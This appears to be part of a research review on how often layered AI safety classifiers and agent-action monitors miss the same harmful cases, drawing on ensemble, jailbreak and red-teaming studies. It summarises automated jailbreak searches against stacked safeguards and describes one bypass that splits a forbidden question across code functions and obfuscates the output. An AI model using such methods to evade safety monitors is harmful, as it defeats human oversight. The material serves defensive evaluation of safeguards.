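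| Pair of networks | Error rates | Both wrong | φ | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fine-tuned | 26% and 25% | 21% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Both trained from scratch | 42% and 42% | 36% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| One of each | 26% and 42% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The errors of two fine-tuned networks were barely more correlated (φ) than those of two networks trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues infer that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes because they disagreed on fewer images, but those networks also made far fewer mistakes. φ was lower for the mixed pair, mostly because its two networks differed in accuracy, which limits how high φ can be. As a fraction of that maximum, it was about the same as for the other pairs. Having similar weights therefore didn't make errors much more correlated here, perhaps because all the networks had learned from the same images. The experiment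 also didn't include a network fine-tuned from a different pretrained backbone, which would have been the most useful comparison.

Language classifiers may vary more. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that text models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can end up in one of a few loss basins, and that models in different basins sometimes generalized differently to unfamiliar text. Two safety classifiers that share a pretrained model could therefore differ on unusual prompts even if they agree on ordinary ones, but the developer can't count on them ending up in different basins.

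Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, compared ensembles that used one pretrained backbone with ensembles that used several. They used 19 image tasks with 1,000 labeled examples each, and built ensembles of up to 15 networks by averaging. A single fine-tuned network was 70.6% accurate on average. Ensembles made by fine-tuning the same backbone repeatedly reached 74.9% when only the random seed varied and 75.6% when training settings such as the learning rate varied. Using 15 backbones, pretrained on the same images with different seeds, gave 76.5%.

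Most of the improvement was therefore available with a single backbone, although some of it may have come from choosing the best of 60 fine-tuned networks. Using different backbones helped more on altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet than on the 19 tasks. On these unfamiliar images, ensembles with several specialized backbones were on average 2.2 points more accurate than ensembles with one. Attackers also tend to send inputs unlike the training data. Every network learned from the same labeled examples, because Mustafa and colleagues considered the datasets too small to divide.

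### How much training has to differ

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, measured how classifiers' errors differ as their training methods become more different. They collected 82 image classifiers and compared each with the same base network. For the main comparison, they kept only classifiers with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, to limit the effect of differences in accuracy. The correlations below are calculated from the paper's published accuracies and disagreement counts.

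| What differed from the base network | Images that only one of the two got right | φ |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 8.5% | 0.77 |
| Training settings | 8.5% to 11.3% | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Architecture | 10.3% to 14.7% | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Training objective | 12.5% to 12.8% | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Training data, and usually the objective too | 12.5% to 23.0% | 0.37 to 0.65 |

Averaging the base network with a copy trained from another seed gave 77.3% accuracy. Averaging it with the most different network, which was trained on a separate set of images and captions, gave 83.4%.

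The lowest correlations came from networks trained on huge datasets that other teams had collected independently, usually with a different training objective as well. These results support sourcing data separately on a very large scale, but they don't show what happens when a developer splits one pool at random. One network in the last row resembles a safety classifier with a different backbone and the same labels. Its backbone was trained on images and captions, but its final layer was trained on ImageNet, as the base network was. Its φ with the base network was 0.54, compared with 0.77 when only the seed changed, so a new backbone lowered the correlation even though the labeled data wasn't divided.

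Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that large differences in training can make up for a large loss of accuracy. Adding a network that was 63% accurate raised the base network's accuracy from 76% to about 78%. This supports the general idea of trading accuracy for independence, but the weaker network had learned from very different data.

### Measuring errors across language models and vendors

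Two accurate language models will agree on most questions because both are usually right, so a measure of correlated errors needs to correct for accuracy. Two studies from 2025 make this correction in different ways.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

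They then estimated what predicts this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, it was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. On the smaller one, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. One pair, from the companies Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

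This measure doesn't work for safety classifiers, because they can only flag a case or pass it. When two classifiers are both wrong about a case, they always give the same wrong verdict, such as passing a harmful prompt.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

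Observed agreement is the share of cases where both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share for independent models with the same accuracies, *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>). Goel and colleagues extend error consistency to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to each option. For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, their version reduces to the original measure.

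Error consistency can be used for safety classifiers. In the running example, two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful cases, and both miss the same 3.1%, so they are both right or both wrong in 96.2% of cases. If their errors were independent, they would agree in 90.5%. Error consistency is therefore (0.962 − 0.905)/0.095 = 0.6, the same as φ. Error consistency and φ are always equal when both classifiers have the same miss rate.

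Both studies found that more capable models make more similar errors. This may be partly because accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on hard or mislabeled questions. Neither measure corrects for this, although Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some questions are harder than others and that some wrong answers are closer to correct.

### Later measurements

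In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to safety classification. Each model judged which of two answers was better, so it could be wrong in only one way, and the correlation between errors equals φ. The first dataset covers general quality, and the second, PKU-SafeRLHF, covers safety.

| Models | Accuracy, general | φ, general | Accuracy, safety | φ, safety |
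|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

The three models from different companies had the most correlated errors on both datasets. Using different vendors therefore didn't make the errors independent, and on the safety data the correlation was as high as the 0.6 assumed in the running example for two classifiers trained on the same data. These three models matched the safety labels only 71% of the time, so some of their shared "errors" may be cases where the label is wrong or debatable.

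Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, using the small models' errors to estimate how hard each pair of answers was. The average correlation between the large models stayed at 0.47 on the general data and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety data. But large models may find different pairs hard than small models do, so the adjustment doesn't rule out difficulty as an explanation for the correlation.

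In one comparison, two judges fine-tuned from the same Qwen model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24. Sharing a backbone therefore seems to raise the correlation, though 0.36 to 0.39 is still below the 0.56 between strong models from three companies.

Other results from 2026 are mixed on how much a model's family affects error correlation. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that handle text and images, and found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. That study covers only a few models, but it is a reason for developers to measure the error correlation between two models instead of inferring it from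 their families.

Pairing a strong model with a weak one can reduce the overlap in their errors. In Hossain and colleagues' general data, the average error correlation was 0.42 between large models from different companies but only 0.07 between a large model and a small one. The difference in accuracy limits the second correlation to about 0.49, so unequal error rates alone don't explain the low value. At these averages, two large models would both be wrong about 5.3% of the time, and a large and a small one about 4.8%. But under a veto, a small model that is wrong a third of the time would probably raise far too many false alarms.

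Correlated errors also affect votes more than vetoes, because a veto needs only one correct verdict. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

### Whether a strong backbone makes splitting cheaper

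The evidence supports the idea that a good shared backbone reduces the amount of data each layer needs. A developer could argue from this that splitting the data does little harm. In Neyshabur and colleagues' experiments on clip art, pretraining raised accuracy from 58% to 74% with the same labeled images. Mustafa and colleagues found that, with 1,000 examples per task, even an ensemble of networks trained from scratch couldn't match one fine-tuned network. Probes on larger language models also needed fewer labels to reach a given error.

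In the running example, suppose that with a strong backbone, a split raises each layer's miss rate to only 5.2%, instead of 6%. The break-even correlation then rises from 0.49 to 0.57, so φ has to fall only slightly below 0.6 for the split to help. But a strong backbone probably also makes φ fall less, as with any classifier whose learning curve is flat. With miss rates of 5.2%, the joint miss rate would be 2.7% if φ fell to 0.5, but would stay at 3.1% if φ fell only to 0.57.

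Changing one backbone and training both classifiers on all 40,000 examples avoids the loss of data. If φ were 0.45 and both still missed 5%, the joint miss rate would be 2.4%. If the second backbone were weaker and its classifier missed 7%, the joint miss rate at the same φ would be 2.9%. The second backbone therefore also has to suit the task. Mustafa and colleagues found that ensembles of randomly chosen backbones performed worse than ensembles of backbones chosen for their suitability to the task.

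No published experiment appears to vary both the backbone and the division of safety data. Hassan and colleagues designed their system to accept any small prompt classifier as a backbone, but tested it with only one. A direct test would need four pairs of classifiers.

| | Both train on the same 40,000 examples | Each trains on a different 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
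| Different backbones | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |

The researchers would repeat each pair with several seeds and splits, set thresholds so that every stack blocked the same share of harmless cases, and count joint misses on a source-disjoint test. Comparing pairs 1 and 2 would show the effect of splitting the data when both classifiers use the same backbone, and comparing pairs 3 and 4 would show the effect when the backbones differ. The second effect could be smaller if classifiers with different backbones already miss different cases when their data has the same gap. It could be larger if the labeled data is the main thing the two classifiers still share.

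## Measurements of how often assembled safeguards fail together

Two studies from 2026 measured how often different layers in stacks of existing safeguards miss the same cases. One attacked seven safeguards around a chat model, and the other ran a set of rules and several language-model judges on the actions of AI agents.

### Seven safeguards and three quantities

*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, August 2026) tested its safeguards against an attacker who adapts to them. Except where noted, the figures here come from the November revision, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed).

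Two of the seven safeguards are filters that compute simple statistics of a prompt's text. Two are probes that read the protected model's activations at different depths, and one is a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The last two change the protected model's input. One adds an instruction that encourages refusals, and the other has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority. The probes were trained on the same examples, and the guard model was trained on entirely different ones.

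An automated search looked for a prompt that would get a harmful answer to each of 100 harmful requests despite the safeguard. The researchers repeated every search three times with different random seeds. Most of their results are for Vicuna, a small open-weight model (anyone can download it) with weak protections of its own. They then repeated the tests on Llama 2, which is just as old but refuses more readily. A miss here means the model gave an answer that another language model judged harmful, so a prompt that passes a filter but gets a refusal doesn't count.

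They measured three quantities:

- whether the attack succeeds on the same harmful requests when it targets each layer separately, usually with a different prompt for each layer
- whether two layers miss the same prompt, which is the overlap in the joint-miss formula
- how often the attack succeeds against the whole stack

### Requests that succeed against both layers

With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on 74% of the requests to Vicuna. The guard model reduced this to 3%, and the safeguard that alters copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. With each of the other five safeguards, the success rate was between 72% and 75%.

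| What the researchers compared | φ |
|---|---|
| Pairs of safeguards without the guard model (15 pairs) | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Repeats of the same attack with no safeguard (3 pairs) | 0.56 to 0.66, average 0.62 |
| Pairs that include the guard model (6 pairs) | 0.01 to 0.11 |

Two runs of the attack on the unprotected model correlated about as strongly as the pairs in the first row, so the first row's correlations don't establish shared weaknesses. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded the average for repeated attacks, by at most 0.026. The three repeat values differ by up to 0.094, and the 95% interval for a typical pair is 0.34 wide. A second kind of attack gave lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.33 for the pairs and 0.30 on average for repeated attacks, but led to the same conclusion.

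Most of the association arises because some requests are much easier than others to get answered. The researchers measured each request's difficulty by the attack's success rate on the unprotected model. Adjusting for difficulty lowered the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty explains about 71% of the association. They also fitted a statistical model in which the layers' failures are related only through the difficulty of each request. It predicts a φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value.

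These percentages depend on the attack and the model. The adjustment explained only 48% of the association under the second kind of attack, and 34% on Llama 2. The adjustment may also be incomplete, since three runs per request measure difficulty only roughly.

The layers' misses weren't independent overall. For example, the attack succeeded against both probes on 67% of requests, compared with 55% if the successes had been independent. It is unknown whether the safeguards fail independently on requests of equal difficulty, because the correlation of 0.171 that remained after adjusting for difficulty might reflect a shared weakness, imperfect adjustment or chance.

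The experiment couldn't settle this because most of the safeguards had so little effect. Attacking two safeguards that do almost nothing, one after the other, is much like attacking the unprotected model twice, so φ will be close to the repeat-attack value whatever the safeguards have in common. The same two safeguards might fail in quite different cases against an attack that they sometimes stop.

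The guard model did work, but it missed so few requests that its correlations are not very informative. If one layer misses 3% of requests and another misses 72%, φ can't exceed 0.11. The guard model and one of the text filters had a φ of 0.11, so the filter missed nearly everything that the guard model missed, even though a value that low would normally suggest near-independence. The researchers conclude that this kind of analysis is most informative about weak safeguards and least informative about strong ones.

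### Prompts that both layers miss

To see whether layers miss the same prompts, the researchers ran 800 prompts from the searches, eight for each request, through every safeguard and through unprotected Vicuna. One text filter and one probe blocked none of the prompts, so their φ was exactly 1. The other text filter blocked seven, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

The φ of 1 here means that neither the filter nor the probe did anything, since each one's failures also had a φ of 1 with those of the unprotected model. A φ of 1 usually means that two layers have the same blind spots, so without the unprotected model for comparison, a developer could easily conclude that the filter and the probe had learned the same thing.

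A layer that blocks many prompts may still prevent little harm. On Llama 2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but the harmful answers that got past it were nearly the same as those from the unprotected model (φ = 0.965). Most of the prompts it blocked would not have produced harmful answers anyway. An experiment that trains classifiers on separate data should therefore count the harmful answers each classifier prevents as well as the prompts it flags.

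These results come from a single run of the searches, so they have no repeat-attack baseline.

### What gets past the whole stack

The researchers also attacked assembled stacks directly and compared the results with a prediction, the share of requests that succeeded against every layer when the layers were attacked separately.

| Stack | Strongest layer alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
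|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Six safeguards on Llama 2 | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Without the guard model, the stack let through more attacks than expected from the separate attacks on its safeguards. Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but randomness in the attack would produce much of it even without interactions. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna each succeed on 74% of requests, but with a φ of 0.62 between their outcomes, both succeed on only about 67%. The same method would therefore predict a 67% success rate for a stack of two layers that do nothing, when the true rate would be 74%. The figures for the two probes are almost the same.

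The prediction can also be too high. In the August version of the study, the separate attacks implied that 19% of requests would get past the six safeguards, but the direct attack got none through. The revised search did find prompts that passed all six, so zero successes may show only that the search was too weak.

Results for one attack may not carry over to another. The guard model let through 3% of requests under the main attack but 19% under the second, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who compared shared and divided training data under only one attack could pick the arrangement that works better against that attack but worse against others.

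The assembled stack also refused 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, 23 more than the 60 that at least one safeguard had refused when tested separately. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or its context, so the model and the other layers may respond differently when all seven run together. This shouldn't happen with two classifiers that only read an exchange and each decide whether to block it.

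### Counting equivalent independent layers

Yang tested checks on agents' actions, such as running a command or changing a database. The test set has 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 should be blocked. The stack has a layer of 174 handwritten rules, which search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and four language-model judges, three of which are Claude models and one GPT-5.5.

Each layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Under Yang's strict definition, any verdict except "block" on a dangerous action is a miss. The lenient definition also counts "review" as a catch. The definition makes the most difference for GPT-5.5, which sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to review. Its miss rate was 1.4% under the lenient definition and 9.8% under the strict one.

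Yang expresses a stack's joint miss rate as a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would together have the same joint miss rate, if each missed a share *g* of cases. Here *g* is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Together, *n* such layers would miss a share *g<sup>n</sup>*. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate *J* and taking logarithms gives

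*n* = ln *J* / ln *g*.

By the lenient definition, two of the Claude judges each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%, and both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. The result is

*n* = ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = 2.961 / 2.250 = 1.32.

The second judge therefore added only about a third of what an independent layer would have added. The rule layer missed 13.4% alone and seven actions, or 1.25%, when combined with one of these judges. The geometric mean of the two layers' individual miss rates, 13.4% and 10.5%, is 11.9%, and the same calculation gives 2.06 equivalent layers. The result is slightly above 2 because the two layers' misses overlapped a little less than independent misses would.

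The next table uses the strict definition. The minimum is the count a stack would have if its most accurate layer missed only cases that every other layer also missed. This minimum exceeds 1 when the layers' miss rates differ.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Minimum possible |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
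| Rule layer and all four judges | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The last figure is very uncertain because only two actions got past all five layers. Adding a judge from another company didn't help much. Yang also ran a DeepSeek model on part of the test set. There, pairing it with any of the other judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 equivalent layers, while pairing it with the rule layer gave 1.83. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a different count, designed for majority votes, and finds that nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent voters.

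The number of equivalent layers measures how much the classifiers' misses overlap, and a higher number doesn't always mean the stack stops more harm. In the running example, two classifiers trained on the same data each miss 5% of harmful cases and together miss 3.1%, so they are worth 1.16 layers. If dividing the data raised each miss rate to 8% and lowered φ to 0.33, the joint miss rate would stay at about 3.1%, but the stack would be worth 1.38 layers. (These numbers are illustrative.) A developer deciding whether to divide the data should therefore compare joint miss rates.

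### Why more accurate rules added nothing

Yang also added rules for cloud services to the rule layer. By the strict definition, this lowered the layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but no stack of the rule layer and three judges caught any more dangerous actions. At least three of the four judges already caught each action that the new rules caught, so any three judges would have stopped it anyway.

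A stack of three judges missed some dangerous actions, and the table shows how many of those each addition caught. The ranges cover the four possible choices of three judges.

| Addition to three judges | Its own miss rate | Additional actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| Rule layer with cloud rules | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0 to 13 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 to 3 |

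The rule layer added much more than the average judge did, though the two were about equally accurate. The simple list of patterns added almost nothing, so low accuracy was not an advantage in itself.

The same reasoning applies to the accuracy that classifiers lose when a developer divides their training data. If each classifier still catches most of what the other newly misses, a veto stack catches nearly as much as before.

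### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that similar safeguards often miss the same cases, but their numbers are not directly comparable.

| | Alotaibi and colleagues | Yang |
|---|---|---|
| A miss | The model gives a harmful answer | A layer fails to stop a dangerous action |
| Adaptive attacker | Yes | No |
| Harmful cases | 100 requests, three runs each | 560 actions |
| Measure of difficulty | Attack's success with no safeguard | Share of other layers that miss the case |
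| Overlap explained by difficulty | 34% to 83% | 32% to 62% |
| Typical 95% intervals | About 0.34 wide for φ | 0.1 to 0.2 layers wide for two judges, 0.5 to 0.7 for rules and a judge |

Yang's estimate of how much difficulty explains depends heavily on which other layers are used to measure it. By the lenient definition, difficulty explains 54% of the judges' excess joint misses when it is measured from the other two judges' misses, but only 32% when the rule layer's misses are included. The rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model, so including them makes the measure less accurate. Neither study therefore establishes that the remaining overlap comes from a shared weakness.

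Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Before collecting new verdicts from the Claude judges, Yang set a standard for declaring independence. It required the whole 90% interval for the odds ratio, which measures how much the odds of a miss by the rule layer change when a judge misses, to lie between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs met this standard. For GPT-5.5, the interval ran from 0.31 to 10 under the lenient definition, so the data are compatible with a strong association.

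The rules may also have had an advantage on much of the test set, because their developers tuned them on 300 of the actions and added more rules after seeing failures among another 630. On the remaining 189 actions, the rule layer missed 53% of the dangerous ones. By the strict definition, pairing the rule layer with each judge gave 1.75 to 2.05 equivalent layers on those 189 actions, compared with 1.26 to 1.62 for pairs of judges, but the intervals overlapped. On risky code from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, pairs that included the rule layer were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

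The low correlation between rules and judges may also not hold under attack. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) found that, across 66 pairs of monitors, how often a pair failed together without an attack barely predicted how often it failed together under attack (rank correlation 0.135).

Neither study varied the training data, so neither measures how much dividing it would help. Alotaibi and colleagues' two probes shared their training examples and had the highest φ of any pair, at 0.65. But this was only 0.026 above the repeat-attack average, and the two probes also read the same model and work the same way. In Yang's study, the layer that differed most from the others was a set of handwritten rules with no training data. Its low correlation with the judges supports combining different kinds of safeguard, but two classifiers of the same kind trained on different halves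 of a pool would differ much less.

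## Evidence for diversity without dividing the data

A developer can also try to make classifiers' errors less correlated while training each one on the whole pool. In the running example, a change of design that lowered the error correlation φ from 0.6 to 0.5, with each classifier still missing 5% of harmful cases, would reduce the joint miss rate from 3.1% to 2.6%. A split that raised each miss rate to 6% would have to lower φ to 0.40 to do as well. (These numbers, like those in the worked examples below, are illustrative.)

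### A probe paired with a fine-tuned classifier

Anthropic took this approach in the system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026. A linear probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, during every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores, both expressed as log-odds:

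final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score.

The design is an escalation cascade whose second step takes a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores. For example, if the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. A harmful exchange that the probe scores below the first threshold gets through, whatever score the classifier would have given it.

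Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of it, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Paid testers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. No attack worked on all eight.

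The evidence that pairing helped comes from a separate comparison on about 7,000 exchanges written by human attackers. It tested an earlier probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and two fine-tuned classifiers, one based on Haiku 4.5 and one on a model a third its size. Each classifier and combination was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, slightly more than the larger fine-tuned classifier. Combining the probe with that classifier worked much better than using either alone, while combining the two fine-tuned classifiers helped only modestly.

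All three classifiers learned from the same distribution of data, although the probe needed only a quarter of the examples. Yet the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's was lower than that between the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores. Lower correlation makes averaging scores more effective. If two equally accurate classifiers have normally distributed scores with correlation *r*, averaging the scores moves harmful and harmless cases further apart, in standard deviations, by a factor of √(2/(1 + *r*)). At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, if each classifier misses 5% of attacks, their average misses 3.9% when *r* is 0.9 and 1.4% when *r* is 0.6.

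Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which inflates every pair's results. This probably matters little for the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights worked nearly as well. The cause of the lower correlation is less clear, because the probe differed from the fine-tuned classifiers in its method, the model it read and its labels, which came from another classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4. The rank correlation also covers scores on all the attacks, including those both classifiers caught easily, so it doesn't measure how often both missed the same attack.

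### One full view against two partial views

Giving classifiers different inputs doesn't always help. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs, and neither received the other's input. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with a single classifier given the whole exchange, and later with two cascades.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Relative computation | Real traffic refused |
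|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier and output classifier | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The single exchange classifier had half the vulnerability rate of the pair and refused less real traffic, but it used 50% more computation. Some attacks on the pair exploited the fact that one classifier checked only the prompt and the other only the output. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across several functions in a program, then ask the model to reassemble it and answer with extra characters between the letters. The prompt then looked like code and the output looked like gibberish. More training data would not have given either classifier the missing half of the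 exchange.

Such attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another.

Anthropic used its ordinary input classifier as the exchange classifier, with no special training, so the improvement didn't come from different training data. Part of the improvement may have come from model size, because the old output classifier was smaller. The two systems also protected different models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

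The counts are also small. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable per attempt, the exchange classifier would have had about a 25% chance of accounting for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities. For the last two rows, the corresponding chance is about 50%. The comparison on 7,000 fixed attacks is therefore better evidence for adding a probe than the testers' results. Nobody has reported whether adding an output classifier to the exchange classifier would catch more. That would be a fairer test of a second, partial view.

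### Different seeds, models and rules

As the image experiments showed, retraining with another random seed adds a little variety, and a different backbone adds more.

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with language models that judge whether an answer is harmful. Chen and colleagues collected answers from five chat models to 5,000 prompts. Three judges classified each answer by majority vote. The judges were either three runs of one Llama model, which differ only through random sampling, or three different models from a pool of six. They tried all 20 trios from that pool, and the table gives the medians.

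| Model that wrote the answers | Harmful answers caught, same judge three times | Harmful answers caught, mixed judges | False alarms, same judge three times | False alarms, mixed judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 49.6% | 43.6% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| GLM-4-32B | 51.4% | 41.4% | 6.4% | 4.7% |
| phi-4 | 30.6% | 21.6% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 49.5% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.6% | 68.2% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

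On the GLM models, a larger share of the mixed committees' flags were correct, which Chen and colleagues count as an advantage of mixing. But the typical mixed committee always either caught less with fewer false alarms or caught more with more false alarms. Changing a single judge's threshold would have the same effect. Because the experiment didn't fix the false-alarm rate, it can't separate the benefit of variety from the effect of a change in strictness.

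A large Qwen model produced the reference labels, and a check of 100 of them included only eight answers that both annotators called harmful. But one example shows the kind of shared miss that mixing model families can prevent. All three runs of the Llama judge passed a story about humiliating a boy, while two judges from other families flagged it.

When a system averages its classifiers' outputs, their quality may matter more than their variety. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 image classifiers. When members were equally good, mixing architectures gave slightly better results than repeating one. But the best ensembles had the best members, even though those members made nearly identical predictions. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from using a better backbone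 for both classifiers than from adding a second, weaker backbone.

Fixed rules don't depend on the pool of training data, and in Yang's study they overlapped least with the language-model judges. However, attackers who know the rules may find them easy to avoid.

### Penalizing agreement during training

Varying seeds, backbones or rules leaves the amount of disagreement to chance. Negative correlation learning, which Liu and Yao introduced in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), trains networks to disagree. The networks train at the same time on the same data, and each network's loss includes a penalty for errors that correlate with the others'.

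For squared error, this penalty is equivalent to a reward for ambiguity, apart from a scaling factor. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, write the objective as

training loss = members' average error − β × ambiguity.

At β = 0, each network trains independently. At β = 1, the loss is exactly the error of the ensemble's average prediction, by Krogh and Vedelsby's formula, so the networks train as one large model. Above 1, the networks can lower the loss without limit by moving their predictions apart, and training breaks down.

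Liu and Yao's *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999) reports that small networks generalized well on problems including predicting a chaotic time series and assessing credit card applications. The results are much worse with large networks. Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of eight kinds of image classifier on ImageNet, and joint training (β = 1) was less accurate than independent training for every kind. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.7% with five medium-sized networks, and by 4 to 14 points for the other kinds.

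They attribute this to the networks "colluding". Suppose two classifiers both score a harmful prompt 0.7. Their average error is 0.09 and their ambiguity is zero. If one score rises to 0.9 and the other falls to 0.5, the average error rises to 0.13 and the ambiguity to 0.04. The mean score is still 0.7, so at β = 1 the training loss is still 0.09. The move carries no penalty, although the second classifier is now much worse. At β = 0.5, the same move would raise the loss from 0.09 to 0.11.

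On four numerical prediction tasks, Jeffares and colleagues subtracted each network's constant shift from its outputs. At β = 1, this typically removed about half of the ensemble's apparent diversity. Diversity from constant shifts is worthless under a veto, because a developer who sets each classifier's threshold separately would cancel the shift and get the same verdicts as without it. Removing a few members at random also damaged jointly trained ensembles far more than independent ones. This dependence is a serious fault in a veto stack, because its layers need to work individually.

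The problems appeared mostly as β approached 1, and Jeffares and colleagues leave open whether a milder setting could work. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik, 2020) had already proposed a method that moves smoothly between the two extremes for many kinds of loss, and argued that the right setting depends on the networks.

### The case against forced disagreement

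Abe and colleagues tested both weaker and stronger pressure on classifiers to disagree, using four penalties. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four image classifiers and compared each with an ordinary ensemble whose members learned independently.

| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles pushed to disagree | 86 | 134 |
| Result | 73% did better | 61% did worse, 29% showed no significant change |

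On ImageNet, the strongest pressure toward diversity lowered an ensemble's accuracy from 71.5% to 70.2%. By contrast, when large networks were pushed to agree, 74% of ensembles stayed about as accurate or improved.

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to which inputs the pressure affects. A large network is correct and confident on most inputs. Training can't apply the pressure only to inputs the ensemble would get wrong, so it also pulls members away from correct answers. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which members trained under this pressure disagreed most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of those images correctly. Small networks make more mistakes and are less confident, so they can benefit more. Abe and colleagues also found exceptions that this explanation predicts. Large networks that predicted a quantity instead of a class could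 benefit from the pressure, and a training method that discourages overconfidence made the pressure less harmful to classifiers.

Safety classifiers fine-tuned from language models are much larger than any of these networks, so the objection probably applies to them. It is also relevant to dividing the data, which likewise weakens each classifier in the hope of more varied errors.

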